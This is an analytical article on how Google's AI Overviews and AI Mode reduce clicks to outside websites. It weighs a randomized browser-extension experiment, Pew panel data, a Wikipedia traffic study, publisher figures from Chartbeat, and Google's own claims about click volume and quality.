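In early 2026, more than six months before Google began opening AI Overviews at full length, Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University hid the summaries from several hundred people and recorded what those people clicked. They published a first draft of their paper, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, in April and a revision in June. They found that AI Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by 38% on the searches where they appeared. People who stopped seeing the summaries were as satisfied with Google as people who still saw them.

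Most earlier studies compared searches with and without an AI Overview, or compared traffic before and after Google introduced the feature. Someone who types a question may be less likely to click than someone who types the name of a shop, whether or not Google shows a summary. Assigning people at random removes that problem because the groups differ only in what they see.

### How the experiment worked

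Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed a Chrome extension that checked their previous 20 days of browsing history and excluded people who rarely searched or who used the computer mainly for paid surveys. Of 3,710 people who started the screening, 1,065 took part in the main study, according to PPC Land. The researchers removed 19 people who worked for Google's programme for rating search results, because they don't search like ordinary users.

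The extension then put each person in one of three groups for two weeks:

- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw Google without AI Overviews. The extension removed each one as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode every time they searched.

For the group without AI Overviews, the extension also recorded when Google had tried to show one, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search in both groups. Searches that triggered no AI Overview served as a check. The extension changed nothing on those pages, so clicks should have been about equal in both groups.

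Few participants seem to have noticed the change. At the end of the study, over 95% of the first two groups said they had noticed nothing different or weren't sure.

*AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the plan the researchers registered in January, set a target of about 1,500 participants. They fell well short, but they had estimated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks. The smaller sample matters little for the main result but more for the less common types of search.

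### The effect on clicks

People made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search when an AI Overview appeared, and 0.61 when the extension hid it. These figures exclude clicks on advertisements but include clicks on the source links inside the AI Overview, so those links did not make up for the loss. On searches that triggered no AI Overview, the averages were 0.63 and 0.66, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

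The share of searches without an outside click was 72% with the AI Overview and 54% without it. Agarwal and Sen count a search as zero-click even if the person clicked an advertisement.

The June revision changed these numbers only slightly. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the averages were 0.37 and 0.62, a fall of 39.8%, and that zero-click searches were 34.5% more common when an AI Overview appeared.

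Clicks on advertisements did not measurably change. Both groups clicked about two ads per 100 searches of the kind that triggered an AI Overview. With so few clicks, the experiment could have missed a fairly large proportional change, and the paper describes this estimate as less precise. The evidence that websites lost visits is therefore stronger than the evidence that advertisers did not.

AI Overviews might also make searching so convenient that people search more, which could offset some of the lost visits. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise. Over the two weeks, people who saw AI Overviews made 98 searches on average, and people who didn't made about five fewer. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true difference could range from about 22 fewer searches without AI Overviews to 12 more.

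The main conclusion doesn't depend on that estimate, because the researchers also totalled each person's clicks over the fortnight. On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it made about 16 clicks to outside sites, compared with 23 to 24 for people who didn't. Those totals already include any effect on how often people searched.

Agarwal and Sen wrote in August that links inside AI Overviews accounted for about 8% of clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews. That study observed 900 American adults for a month without changing what they saw.

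### What the loss amounts to over 1,000 searches

The 40% drop in clicks applies only to searches that trigger an AI Overview, which were 42% of the total in the April draft. People often quote the figure without this condition. For example, *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), a commentary on competition policy, has the subtitle "AI Overviews Cut Clicks 40% and Give Users Nothing".

| Type of search | Number of searches | Outside clicks, AI Overviews shown | Outside clicks, AI Overviews hidden |
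|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers an AI Overview | 420 | 160 | 256 |
| Does not trigger one | 580 | 365 | 365 |
| Total | 1,000 | 525 | 621 |

AI Overviews therefore reduced clicks to websites by about 96 per 1,000 searches, or roughly 15%. The second row of the table uses a rate of 0.63 clicks for both groups. Using the 0.66 that the researchers recorded for the group without AI Overviews would raise the overall reduction to about 18%, but the extra clicks came from pages that the extension had not altered.

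The average also hides large differences between websites. A site that people find mostly by asking Google questions could lose nearly 40% of its visits from Google, while one that people look up by name might lose almost none.

The 42% share is about three times the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found for trending queries. The experiment is probably the better guide to everyday use because it recorded what people searched for in their own browsers. If Google expanded every AI Overview, the new format could reach up to about four in ten searches, rather than the one in seven suggested by the trending-query figure.

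AI Overviews have become more common since the experiment, at least on searches for big brand names. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* (2026) reports that Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, checked the results pages for the names of 100 global brands each week. On 1 July, five of the 98 usable results pages had an AI Overview, and by 30 September, 63 of 100 did.

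Many people who type a company's name want its website and may click on it regardless of what Google puts above it. Each new AI Overview could therefore reduce clicks by less than those in the experiment did, so it would be a mistake to multiply the experiment's loss per search by this higher share.

### Where the clicks disappeared

Almost all of the loss came from searches where the AI Overview was the first thing on the page. It was in that position more than 80% of the time. In those cases, people made 0.32 outside clicks per search with the AI Overview and 0.60 without it. When the AI Overview was further down, they made 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it.

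The experiment can't show whether Google could end the loss by moving AI Overviews down the page, because Google chose their positions and the researchers did not randomise them. The 0.68 figure suggests that the searches with a lower AI Overview were different from those with one at the top. People clicked about twice as often on them, so Google may place the summary lower when it expects people to want a website. A test that moved the same AI Overview up and down the page would settle the question.

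The highest organic results lost the most clicks. The first organic result received 0.12 clicks per search when an AI Overview appeared at the top, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the overview. Clicks on the second and third results also roughly halved, from a lower starting point.

The revised paper also divides searches by purpose. Informational searches, where people want to learn something, made up 71% of the total. Hiding the AI Overview added 0.26 clicks per search on the informational searches that triggered one. The researchers found no clear effect for navigational searches, where people want a particular site, or for transactional ones, where they want to buy or do something.

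The results for navigational and transactional searches are weak, however. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that 53% of informational searches triggered an AI Overview, compared with 15% of navigational searches and 6% of transactional ones. Transactional searches were 12% of the 68,089 in the revised data, so only about 500 of them triggered an AI Overview. The experiment is therefore of little use to a hotel that wants to know whether an AI Overview above a search for rooms reduces its bookings.

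Hiding AI Overviews added about 0.32 clicks per search for people older than 37, the median age in the sample, and 0.18 for the rest. The effect was also larger for people who had said they were comfortable using AI tools (0.28) than for others (0.15), perhaps because they were more willing to accept the summary as an answer. Gender and race made no clear difference.

### The quality of the lost visits

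Fewer clicks would matter less to publishers if AI Overviews mainly removed low-value visits, such as those where someone opens a page, finds it useless and leaves. Google has publicly made a similar argument. In the June revision, Agarwal and Sen tested it by looking at what people did after clicking.

The researchers found no significant difference between the groups. About four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab ended with a return to the results page, and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without further activity. Time on the site was also similar.

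When the extension hid AI Overviews, about 40% of the clicks were ones that would not otherwise have happened. If these extra visits had been twice as likely as the others to end within ten seconds, the share of such short visits would have risen from 18% to about 25%. Instead, it stayed about the same.

But short visits and returns to the results page are crude measures, and the researchers couldn't see whether people bought anything or subscribed. Google may also mean that people who click a link inside an AI Overview are especially interested visitors. The experiment recorded too few of those clicks to test this, according to Sen in Seufert's podcast interview with both authors, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*.

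### What happened when the groups switched

After the two weeks, participants received their payment and could uninstall the extension. About 60% kept it, and the researchers swapped the conditions of the first two groups. People who lost AI Overviews clicked more, and people who got them back clicked less.

The people who stayed may not be typical, but they changed their behaviour when the page changed, which makes it harder to attribute the main finding to a hidden difference between the groups. The result also suggests that the effect begins quickly.

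The switch can't show whether the effect will last. In the interview, Sen says people might learn to scroll past AI Overviews, in which case the measured loss would be an upper limit. Sen also says the loss could grow if Google makes Search more like AI Mode.

### What searchers thought of it

People whose AI Overviews were hidden rated Google Search about as highly as those who still saw them. At the end of the two weeks, the researchers asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, their overall satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. More than 90% of those eligible replied, and both groups averaged about 4 on all three questions. If AI Overviews save people trouble, hiding them should have lowered these scores.

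The researchers surveyed participants after paying the bonus and telling them that their answers would not affect it, so participants had little reason to give flattering answers. Most also didn't know that the extension had changed anything, so they were probably not guessing what the researchers wanted to hear.

Agarwal attributes this to people paying attention to whatever is at the top of the page. They read an AI Overview and stop there if one appears, but if the page starts with links, they click one without looking for a summary and are just as satisfied.

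The scores make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one, so they can't support Radsch's subtitle that AI Overviews "give users nothing". Agarwal points out that people were remembering two weeks of searching. Someone who saved ten seconds on each of 40 searches has gained something, but may not think of it when a questionnaire asks about Google in general.

Researchers could get closer to the answer by asking users how satisfied they are at the time of the search. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 6,589 ratings from about 5,400 users of a search engine that displayed a short questionnaire directly under its AI summaries. A version of Agarwal and Sen's experiment that asked both groups similar questions after individual searches would be a much more sensitive test.

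### Good abandonment

Search engineers call leaving a results page without clicking "abandonment", and they call it "good abandonment" if the person found what they needed on the page. For example, someone might search for "algorithmic", read the meaning and go back to their book. Click counts don't distinguish that search from one where the person reads the same text, can't follow it and gives up.

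The term was in use by 2009, long before AI Overviews, but generated answers make the problem bigger. In the experiment, AI Overviews raised the number of zero-click searches from 540 to 720 per 1,000 searches that triggered one. Publishers lost a visit in each of the additional 180 searches, but searchers may have quickly found what they needed in all, some or none of them. The equal survey scores suggest that most were not serious failures.

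*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), described in November how Microsoft, which runs the search engine Bing, has been trying to tell the two kinds of abandonment apart. Trained judges watch recordings of whole search sessions and decide whether each search succeeded. Each search gets at least two judgments. The researchers then train a model to predict those judgments from signals a search engine can collect automatically, such as scrolling, time on the page and the next query.

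No single signal shows whether a search succeeded, because thirty seconds on a results page could mean the person is reading the answer carefully or can't find it. The model classifies an abandoned search as a success if the person spent some time with the results, didn't scroll immediately or far down the page, and didn't follow up with a reworded query that suggests they were struggling. If someone searches for "algorithmic" and then "algorithmic meaning in simple words", the first search probably failed.

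The judges decided that 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned searches had succeeded, and that 6.5% of the searches with a click had failed. Microsoft deliberately included extra sessions that were hard to interpret, so these percentages don't apply to all searches. They do show that whether someone clicked is not a reliable measure of whether the search succeeded.

The model is still fairly rough. Its balanced accuracy on abandoned searches, which is the average of its accuracy on good and bad abandonments, was 68%. Guessing would score 50%, and Microsoft's previous rule scored 45%. The judges also had to infer from the recordings whether searches had succeeded, because nobody asked the searchers.

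Even so, the method can change how a company interprets a test. In one Microsoft experiment with a new ranking model, clicks went up, which would normally count as an improvement. But the new measure showed that good abandonment had gone down, so some people were probably clicking for answers they had previously found on the results page. The overall success rate had not clearly improved.

### Why the AI Mode results are only exploratory

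People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the group that saw Google as usual. They also rated their overall satisfaction with Google 1.14 points lower on the five-point scale, and the ease of finding information 0.87 points lower.

But many of them did not stay to the end. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a different one that forced Google to show its plain "Web" results. The people who remained were no longer a random group, so comparing them with the others loses the main advantage of random assignment.

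Those who disliked AI Mode most were probably the first to leave, so the true average satisfaction was probably even lower. It is harder to tell how their leaving affected the results for clicks. The people who stayed may have been those happy to read an answer without opening a website, which would make AI Mode look worse for publishers than it is.

The researchers also counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, including all the follow-up questions and clicks. Asking about hotels in Nashville, then parking, then breakfast would count as one search in AI Mode but three on the ordinary results page. This makes clicks per search in AI Mode look higher than they would in a like-for-like comparison.

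Another limitation of the low ratings is that participants had to use AI Mode, even if they only wanted to get to their bank's website. People who choose to open AI Mode presumably have a question that suits it. Google has also changed the underlying model since the experiment, so the ratings apply to compulsory use of AI Mode as it was in early 2026.

Stephanie T. Wang and four co-authors published another experiment in August 2026. According to Lazuk (2026) in *Examining New Research*, the paper's title states that AI in search reduces referrals to publishers "without improving user experience".

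### What this implies for expanded AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen compared showing participants the older, shortened AI Overviews with showing them none. They did not compare the shortened AI Overviews with the expanded ones.

*The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells search-optimisation software, nevertheless calls the 39.8% loss a "floor" for the new format. (SERP means search engine results page.) This is reasonable for any one search, because a longer answer that pushes the links further down seems unlikely to bring back visits that the shorter one had taken away. But 39.8% is an average over many kinds of search, and Google seems to use the expanded format mostly for definitions, where the average loss could be higher or lower.

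There are good reasons to expect some further loss of clicks. The organic results near the top lost the most clicks in the experiment, and on an expanded page people may not see those results until they scroll. Agarwal suggests in the interview that publishers might lose fewer clicks to an AI Overview of only one or two lines. If he is right, they should lose more to a longer one, but he offered this as something to test.

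With a short AI Overview at the top, people still made about 320 outside clicks per 1,000 searches, so expanding the overviews on those searches could remove at most 320 more. People in the AI Mode group made about 30% fewer clicks per search than people using ordinary Google. If expanded overviews caused a similar drop, they would remove about 100 of those 320 clicks. That estimate is probably too high, because AI Mode replaces the list of organic results, while an expanded AI Overview leaves it on the page.

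Some people would also behave the same way in either format, because those who wanted the long answer could already click "Show more" and those who scroll straight away stop the expansion. The extra loss of clicks must come mainly from people who would have read the first few lines and then chosen a website, but now find enough in the rest of the answer.

There may be few such people among those looking up a word. Google had been answering these searches in its dictionary box for years, so a large share of them probably ended without a click before it added any AI. The experiment has no separate figure for definitions, which would be part of the much broader group of informational searches.

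A loss that is small for the web as a whole could still be large for a dictionary site. Suppose 1,000 definition searches used to send 100 people to dictionary sites, and the expanded answer keeps 40 of them on Google. The dictionaries would lose 40% of their visitors from those searches, even though 40 visits is less than half of the 96 that websites lose to AI Overviews across 1,000 ordinary searches.

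Researchers could isolate the effect of the August change with much the same method, using an extension that cuts expanded AI Overviews back to their first few lines for half of the participants. Google can run that test on millions of people, and its August statement suggests that it has run something similar.

### Google's claim that the new format is more helpful

Agarwal and Sen's survey may not contradict Google's unpublished finding that expanded AI Overviews make Search more helpful, although the blog post about the "floor" treats the two as conflicting. The survey compared short AI Overviews with none, while Google presumably compared long ones with short ones. Google can also test on enough people to detect an improvement that a survey of several hundred would miss.

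The survey still gives reason to doubt that the improvement is large. If people didn't notice any loss when the whole AI Overview disappeared, a few more paragraphs are unlikely to have improved their experience much. The low scores for AI Mode also suggest that people don't always want more generated text, though those participants couldn't choose ordinary results instead.

Google's other claim, that people "engage deeper in follow-up exploration", is hard to interpret even as a measure of satisfaction. In Microsoft's method, a reworded query can be a sign that the previous answer failed. Wang, Shi and colleagues similarly say that someone who opens a page after reading an AI summary may have become curious about a related subject, or may still need the answer the summary didn't give.

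The expanded layout also directly affects the signals. A longer answer takes longer to read and makes people scroll further to reach the links, whether or not it helps them. Hwang and colleagues warn that interface changes can alter scrolling and reading time mechanically, and Microsoft doesn't use its measure when a test changes the availability of the data the measure needs. To find out whether longer definitions help, Google would have to ask people or have judges review their searches. A count of follow-up questions wouldn't distinguish people who have become interested in algorithms from people who still don't know what "algorithmic" means.

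## What do traffic records show outside the experiment?

Traffic records can show what happened on phones, in other countries, or to a particular website over a year, which Agarwal and Sen's experiment can't. Like the experiment, most of these records show websites losing visits from Google.

Traffic records can't easily show why a site lost visits. The searches that get an AI Overview may be ones where people would have clicked less anyway. While AI Overviews spread, more people were also asking chatbots, Google was adjusting its ranking, and busy news months were followed by quiet ones. Any of these could have caused a site to lose a third of its Google visits in that time.

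### What a panel of Americans clicked

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 adults throughout March 2025, before AI Mode had launched across the United States and well before expanded AI Overviews. It first published results in July 2025, and a longer account, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed in the summer of 2026.

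The panel's organisers recruit people by contacting a sample of home addresses, which gives a better cross-section of the public than asking for volunteers online. The panelists visited Google results pages 91,121 times, and the researchers recorded what each person did next.

| Next action | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the AI Overview | 1% | not applicable |
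| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People were about half as likely to click a search result when there was an AI Overview. The gap remained when the researchers used a statistical model to account for the query's length and wording and each person's habits, though it was smaller for longer queries.

The 26% figure for ended sessions is harder to interpret because the researchers counted a session as over if the person left the browser for at least five seconds. It therefore includes people who had their answer, people who gave up and people who switched to another program.

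The researchers also didn't see the results pages that the panelists saw. They ran the searches again on 10 and 11 April and checked which ones produced an AI Overview. Some searches must have ended up in the wrong group, which would usually make the two groups look more alike than they were. If a link was no longer on the results page by April, a click on it counted as leaving for some other site. This may be one reason the click rates are so much lower than in the experiment, where people made 0.61 outside clicks per search without an AI Overview.

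Pew's researchers say they can't make causal claims from these data. Their study is most useful as a check on the experiment, because it found a similar pattern in a more representative group of people using Google as they normally would.

### How often AI Overviews appear

About 18% of the panel's searches produced an AI Overview. Other estimates range from 13.7% to 84%, mostly because the researchers tested different searches. The 84% comes from Hu and colleagues' 2025 study of searches about baby care and pregnancy, which the Pew researchers cite.

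| Searches tested | When | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Everything a panel of US adults searched for | March 2025, repeated in April | 18% |
| Baby care and pregnancy queries | Published November 2025 | 84% |
| Everything the experiment's participants searched for | Early 2026 | 42% |
| Trending queries | March and April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Trending queries phrased as questions | March and April 2026 | 64.7% |
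| Names of 100 global brands | 30 September 2026 | 63% |

The 18% and 42% figures best reflect everyday searching because both come from searches people actually typed. Some of the difference between them is probably real growth over the year, but it is not possible to say how much because the two studies also recruited people and detected AI Overviews differently.

A site about pregnancy should expect AI Overviews on most of the searches that bring it visitors, whatever the average is.

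### Wikipedia in English, German and French

Google made AI Overviews part of ordinary Search in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, latest version 27 October 2026) uses this delay to estimate how the feature affected traffic to Wikipedia. About 40% of the traffic to English Wikipedia comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe. The paper compares monthly visits from search engines to the English and German versions of around 500,000 articles, and makes the same comparison for English and French. The data run from December 2023 to December 2024.

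The method is called difference-in-differences, and the averages in the paper are enough to reproduce the result for German:

| Edition | Monthly search visits per article, December to April | May to December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

The English and German editions both lost visits, so AI Overviews can't explain the whole English decline. If English articles had followed the German trend, they would have averaged about 3,764 visits after April. They averaged 3,559, or 5.45% fewer. The comparison with French gives a 4.82% shortfall. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

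The method only works if English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without AI Overviews. If Americans had started using ChatGPT for factual questions sooner than Germans did, English Wikipedia would have lost visits for that reason too, and the estimated effect of AI Overviews would wrongly include those losses.

The researchers tested the assumption in several ways. They found no significant drift between the editions before May 2024, and no effect when they pretended that AI Overviews had arrived in March. They also calculated how far the editions could have drifted apart for other reasons before the result became uncertain. The limit is 40% of the largest change seen before May for German and 35% for French, which is not a wide margin. With only five months of earlier data, they couldn't check whether English traffic normally falls further than German traffic over the summer.

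The estimate also depends on the comparison used. Against Japanese articles, English traffic fell by 16.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give this figure less weight because the readers are less alike and the comparison had to stop before August 2024, when AI Overviews reached Japan. All three comparisons point to a loss, but the estimates range from 5% to 17%, so its size is uncertain.

The 5% loss is compatible with the experiment's 38%, which covers only searches that showed an AI Overview. The 5% applies to all of English Wikipedia's search traffic, including readers in countries without the feature, people using other search engines, and the many American searches that showed no AI Overview. If American readers accounted for the entire loss, it would be about 13% of their visits from search, and the loss on searches that showed an AI Overview would be higher.

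Wikipedia lost visits even though AI Overviews cite it more often than almost any other site. Reddit may have done better. A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, as described by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that comments and the number of people commenting rose in Reddit communities exposed to AI Overviews. Reddit is also among the most cited sources, but it doesn't usually rank near the top of the organic results, so it had fewer visits from those results to lose.

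Google disputes how the Wikipedia study measures referrals (Southern, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, 2026). Separately, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that human traffic between March and August 2025 was 8% lower than a year earlier and blamed both generative AI and social media (Cyber Daily, *Wikipedia says AI is hurting traffic*, 2025). A simple comparison of two years can't separate the effects of AI from those of social media.

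### Publishers' figures

The largest set of publisher data comes from Chartbeat, which sells audience-measurement tools to news sites and other publishers. Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Chartbeat figures in Abu-Fadel (2026), *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*. That was twice the previous year's decline.

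AI Overviews probably don't explain all of the decline in publishers' traffic. If they spread from 18% of searches to 42% over that year, and each one reduced clicks to websites by 0.23, as in the experiment, total clicks to websites would have dropped by about 10%. Either publishers lost far more than the average website, or much of the decline had other causes, or both.

Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. According to Chartbeat data reported by Search Engine Land, search referrals fell over two years by 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% at medium-sized sites, and 22% at sites with more than 100,000 page views a day. Large publishers may have lost less because more people search for them by name, and the experiment found no clear effect on such searches.

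The measured decline in search traffic can depend heavily on the starting month. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reports Chartbeat data for more than 2,500 sites. Their Google search traffic in November 2025 was down by a third from a year earlier, but by only 21% from May 2023. If the two comparisons cover the same sites, traffic was about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023, even though Google had launched AI Overviews in the United States in between. The American presidential election was also in November 2024, which probably raised traffic to news sites that month and made the later decline look larger.

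Search traffic trends also differ by region. In the second quarter of 2026, search engines' share of publishers' page views fell by five percentage points in Southeast Asia, Southern Europe and Latin America, but rose from 41% to 48% in Africa, according to Chartbeat data in PPC Land. A share can rise because other sources of visitors shrink, so the increase doesn't prove that African publishers got more visits from Google. But the regional differences make it harder to treat the decline as one worldwide effect of AI Overviews.

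Chartbeat combines data from thousands of sites around the world that use its tools, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). The sample is large, but it provides little information about shops, hotels or hobby sites.

Individual publishers have reported losses that sound worse. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) says that DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British competition regulator that its click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025, a worst case rather than an average. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, wrote in July 2026 that Google had "basically stopped sending people to websites", including his own (VandeHei, *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*). That may be true of some sites, but it is hard to reconcile with Chartbeat's figures,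 which show that publishers in general still received 60% of the previous year's Google referrals.

Some of the best-known losses also began before AI Overviews existed. Business Insider's organic search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, and the company cut 21% of its staff. AI Overviews were part of ordinary Search in the United States for only the last year of that period.

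### Since the August expansion

Nobody appears to have published a figure that isolates the effect of expanded AI Overviews. Chartbeat's 40% comparison ends a month too early.

Two reports from November cover later traffic, but neither separates out the new format. Ziff Davis, a large American digital publisher, said its organic referrals from Google had fallen by about 37% (Southern (2026), *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Glenn Gabe, the consultant who noticed the change to definitions, looked at five French sites in a comparison about AI Overviews in general. Clicks fell from 750 to 400 a day at one site and from about 80 to 25 at another, while two sites held steady (Rijo (2026), *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400*). Five sites chosen by one consultant can't show how common such losses are.

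A dictionary site could probably use its own traffic records to better judge whether the expanded AI Overview reduced its clicks. In late August, Google showed the expanded version for definition searches on computers but still showed the short version on phones. If the site's clicks from computers fell in September and its clicks from phones did not, the new format would be the likely cause. The Wikipedia study used the same reasoning, with German readers rather than phone users as the comparison group. This method would work only while Google kept the two layouts different.

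### Click rates from search-marketing firms

Companies that sell search data or search-optimisation services have published some of the most quoted numbers. Ahrefs found that AI Overviews cut the click-through rate of the top organic result by 58%. Seer Interactive found that organic click-through rates fell by between 49.4% and 65.2%, and the consultant Kevin Indig measured a drop of more than 50%. *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks*, published by the marketing agency TechWyse, collects all three figures.

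Figures from agencies and data companies deserve less weight than the experiment or the Wikipedia study. Agencies generally use their own clients' accounts, and data companies use lists of keywords they track, which tend to be ones businesses care about. Neither is a random sample of searches. The firms also sell help with the problem they are measuring, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

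A more basic difficulty is that the set of searches with AI Overviews keeps changing. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) reports that the click-through rate on searches without an AI Overview rose from 2.8% in January 2025 to 3.8% in February 2026. People may have started clicking more, or Google may have added AI Overviews to many low-click searches, such as simple factual questions. The second change would raise the average for the remaining searches without anyone changing their behaviour, and the gap between the groups would look like an effect of the summaries.

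According to UCLA Anderson Review, the audience-research company SparkToro analysed Similarweb data and found that as much as 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a public website. That total includes searches that Google was already answering in its older information boxes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI features.

### Google's case

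Google's fullest reply is *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025), an August 2025 post by its head of Search. Reid said total organic clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" compared with the year before. She accepted that people may not click after a quick question like "when is the next full moon". But she said people were also searching more and asking longer questions, and results pages had more links, which gave websites more chances to be visited.

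She also said that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", which it defines as visits where the person doesn't quickly go back to the results. In her account, an AI Overview gives people a general idea of a subject, and those who then click want to go deeper.

Reid said that reports of dramatic losses in traffic often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples, or declines that had started before Google introduced AI features. She acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic but said others were gaining it, especially those with forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand reviews.

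Some of this is right. Business Insider's decline did start early, Gabe's French sites are isolated examples, and the Reddit study is consistent with people moving towards forums. News publishers could also have lost heavily while the total stayed stable, if other kinds of site gained what they lost.

Total clicks from Google could have stayed level even if the experiment's results are right. AI Overviews reduced clicks by about 15% across all the participants' searches, a loss that about 18% more searches would offset. The experiment's estimate of search numbers is too imprecise to rule out that growth, and Google could also have gained searches for other reasons.

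Reid's claim about quality is weaker. Agarwal and Sen tested almost the same thing and found no significant difference. Reid compared two years rather than two versions of a page, so the findings don't strictly contradict each other. But quality could rise between years because of better ranking or less spam, so a rise wouldn't show that AI Overviews had caused it.

Google also rejected Pew's study, saying it used "a skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic". Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* points out that Google didn't explain what was wrong with the queries or offer any numbers of its own, which makes the objection less convincing. Pew's panel is American and fairly small, so it can't represent Google's traffic worldwide, but it is the most representative sample of ordinary searchers that anyone outside Google has published.

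For a long time Google published no click totals, and Reid's post contains none. In July 2026 Nick Fox, a senior vice-president at Google, wrote that Search sends billions of clicks to websites every day and that its AI features alone send billions every week. Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (2026) notes that neither figure came with a baseline or a method. Daily clicks could fall from nine billion to three billion and Google could still describe them as "billions".

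Google's free Search Console tool shows site owners how their pages perform in Search. In June, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced reports on impressions, meaning how often an AI feature showed people a link to the site. On 1 December, Google began adding clicks and click-through rates, and said that 50% of sites with daily impressions in AI features get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall (Schwartz (2026), *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*).

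Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* that early checks by outsiders were mixed. Southern (2026) reports in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* that the combined click-through rate for AI features across ten sites was less than half the rate for web search. This result and Google's could both be correct, because Google counted every site equally, while a combined rate depends mostly on the sites with the most impressions.

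In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) checked a group of sites that he says is not a fair sample of the web. AI impressions had risen on all of them, but the click-through rate had fallen on most. He also points out that AI Overviews sometimes contain a box of news headlines, and that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether clicks on those headlines count. If they do, some publishers' AI click rates will look higher than they are.

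A site can have a high click-through rate from AI Overviews and still lose visits because of them. Suppose 1,000 searches used to bring a gardening site 100 visits through its organic link. Google then adds an AI Overview to all of them and cites the site in 200. The citations bring 24 visits, a rate of 12%, and the organic link now brings 40, a rate of 4%. The citations' click-through rate is three times the organic link's, but the site gets 36 fewer visits in total. Search Console doesn't report how many visits the site would have received without the AI Overview.

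One site tried to get around this by opting out of Google's AI features. It estimated that they had been providing 21% of its clicks, and clicks on its ordinary listings may have risen afterwards (Southern (2026), *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). But opting out only removes a site from the AI Overview, which can still appear above the site's ordinary listing and cite other sources. The test therefore measures the clicks a site gains from being cited, not the clicks it loses because the feature exists.

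Google could settle much of the argument by publishing total clicks by year, country and type of site, or the results of its own tests with AI Overviews switched off.

### From one search to a whole site

The effect on a site depends on how many of its visitors come from Google and how many of those come from searches that now show an AI Overview. The two hypothetical sites below each have 1,000 visits a day and lose 38% of their clicks on the affected searches, as in the experiment.

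| | News site with regular readers | Reference site |
|---|---|---|
| Visits from Google Search | 300 | 900 |
| Of these, from searches that now show an AI Overview | 120 | 700 |
| Visits lost | 46 | 266 |
| Loss as a share of Google visits | 15% | 30% |
| Loss as a share of all visits | 5% | 27% |

Chartbeat's data show publishers in a position similar to the news site's. Page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, but publishers' total weekly page views fell by only 6% from 2024 to 2025, which Search Engine Land calls a typical swing. People were still arriving directly, through links on the publishers' own pages, and through messaging apps. Axios reports that page views from ChatGPT more than tripled, but chatbots still provided less than 1% of the total.

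The effect on revenue also depends on how much of it comes from search. In August 2025, Ziff Davis said that about 35% of its revenue came from advertising on its own web traffic, and that about 40% of that came from search, according to PPC Land. Search traffic therefore brought in roughly 14% of the company's revenue. If the 37% fall in Google referrals reduced that income in proportion, Ziff Davis would lose about 5% of its total revenue. With the same fall, a dictionary funded by advertising that gets nearly all its readers from Google would lose more than a third.

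## How accurate are the answers, and where do they come from?

Few people check an AI Overview against its sources. People in the Pew Research Center's panel very rarely clicked on the cited pages. An expanded AI Overview shows searchers more text, and many will read nothing else on the subject.

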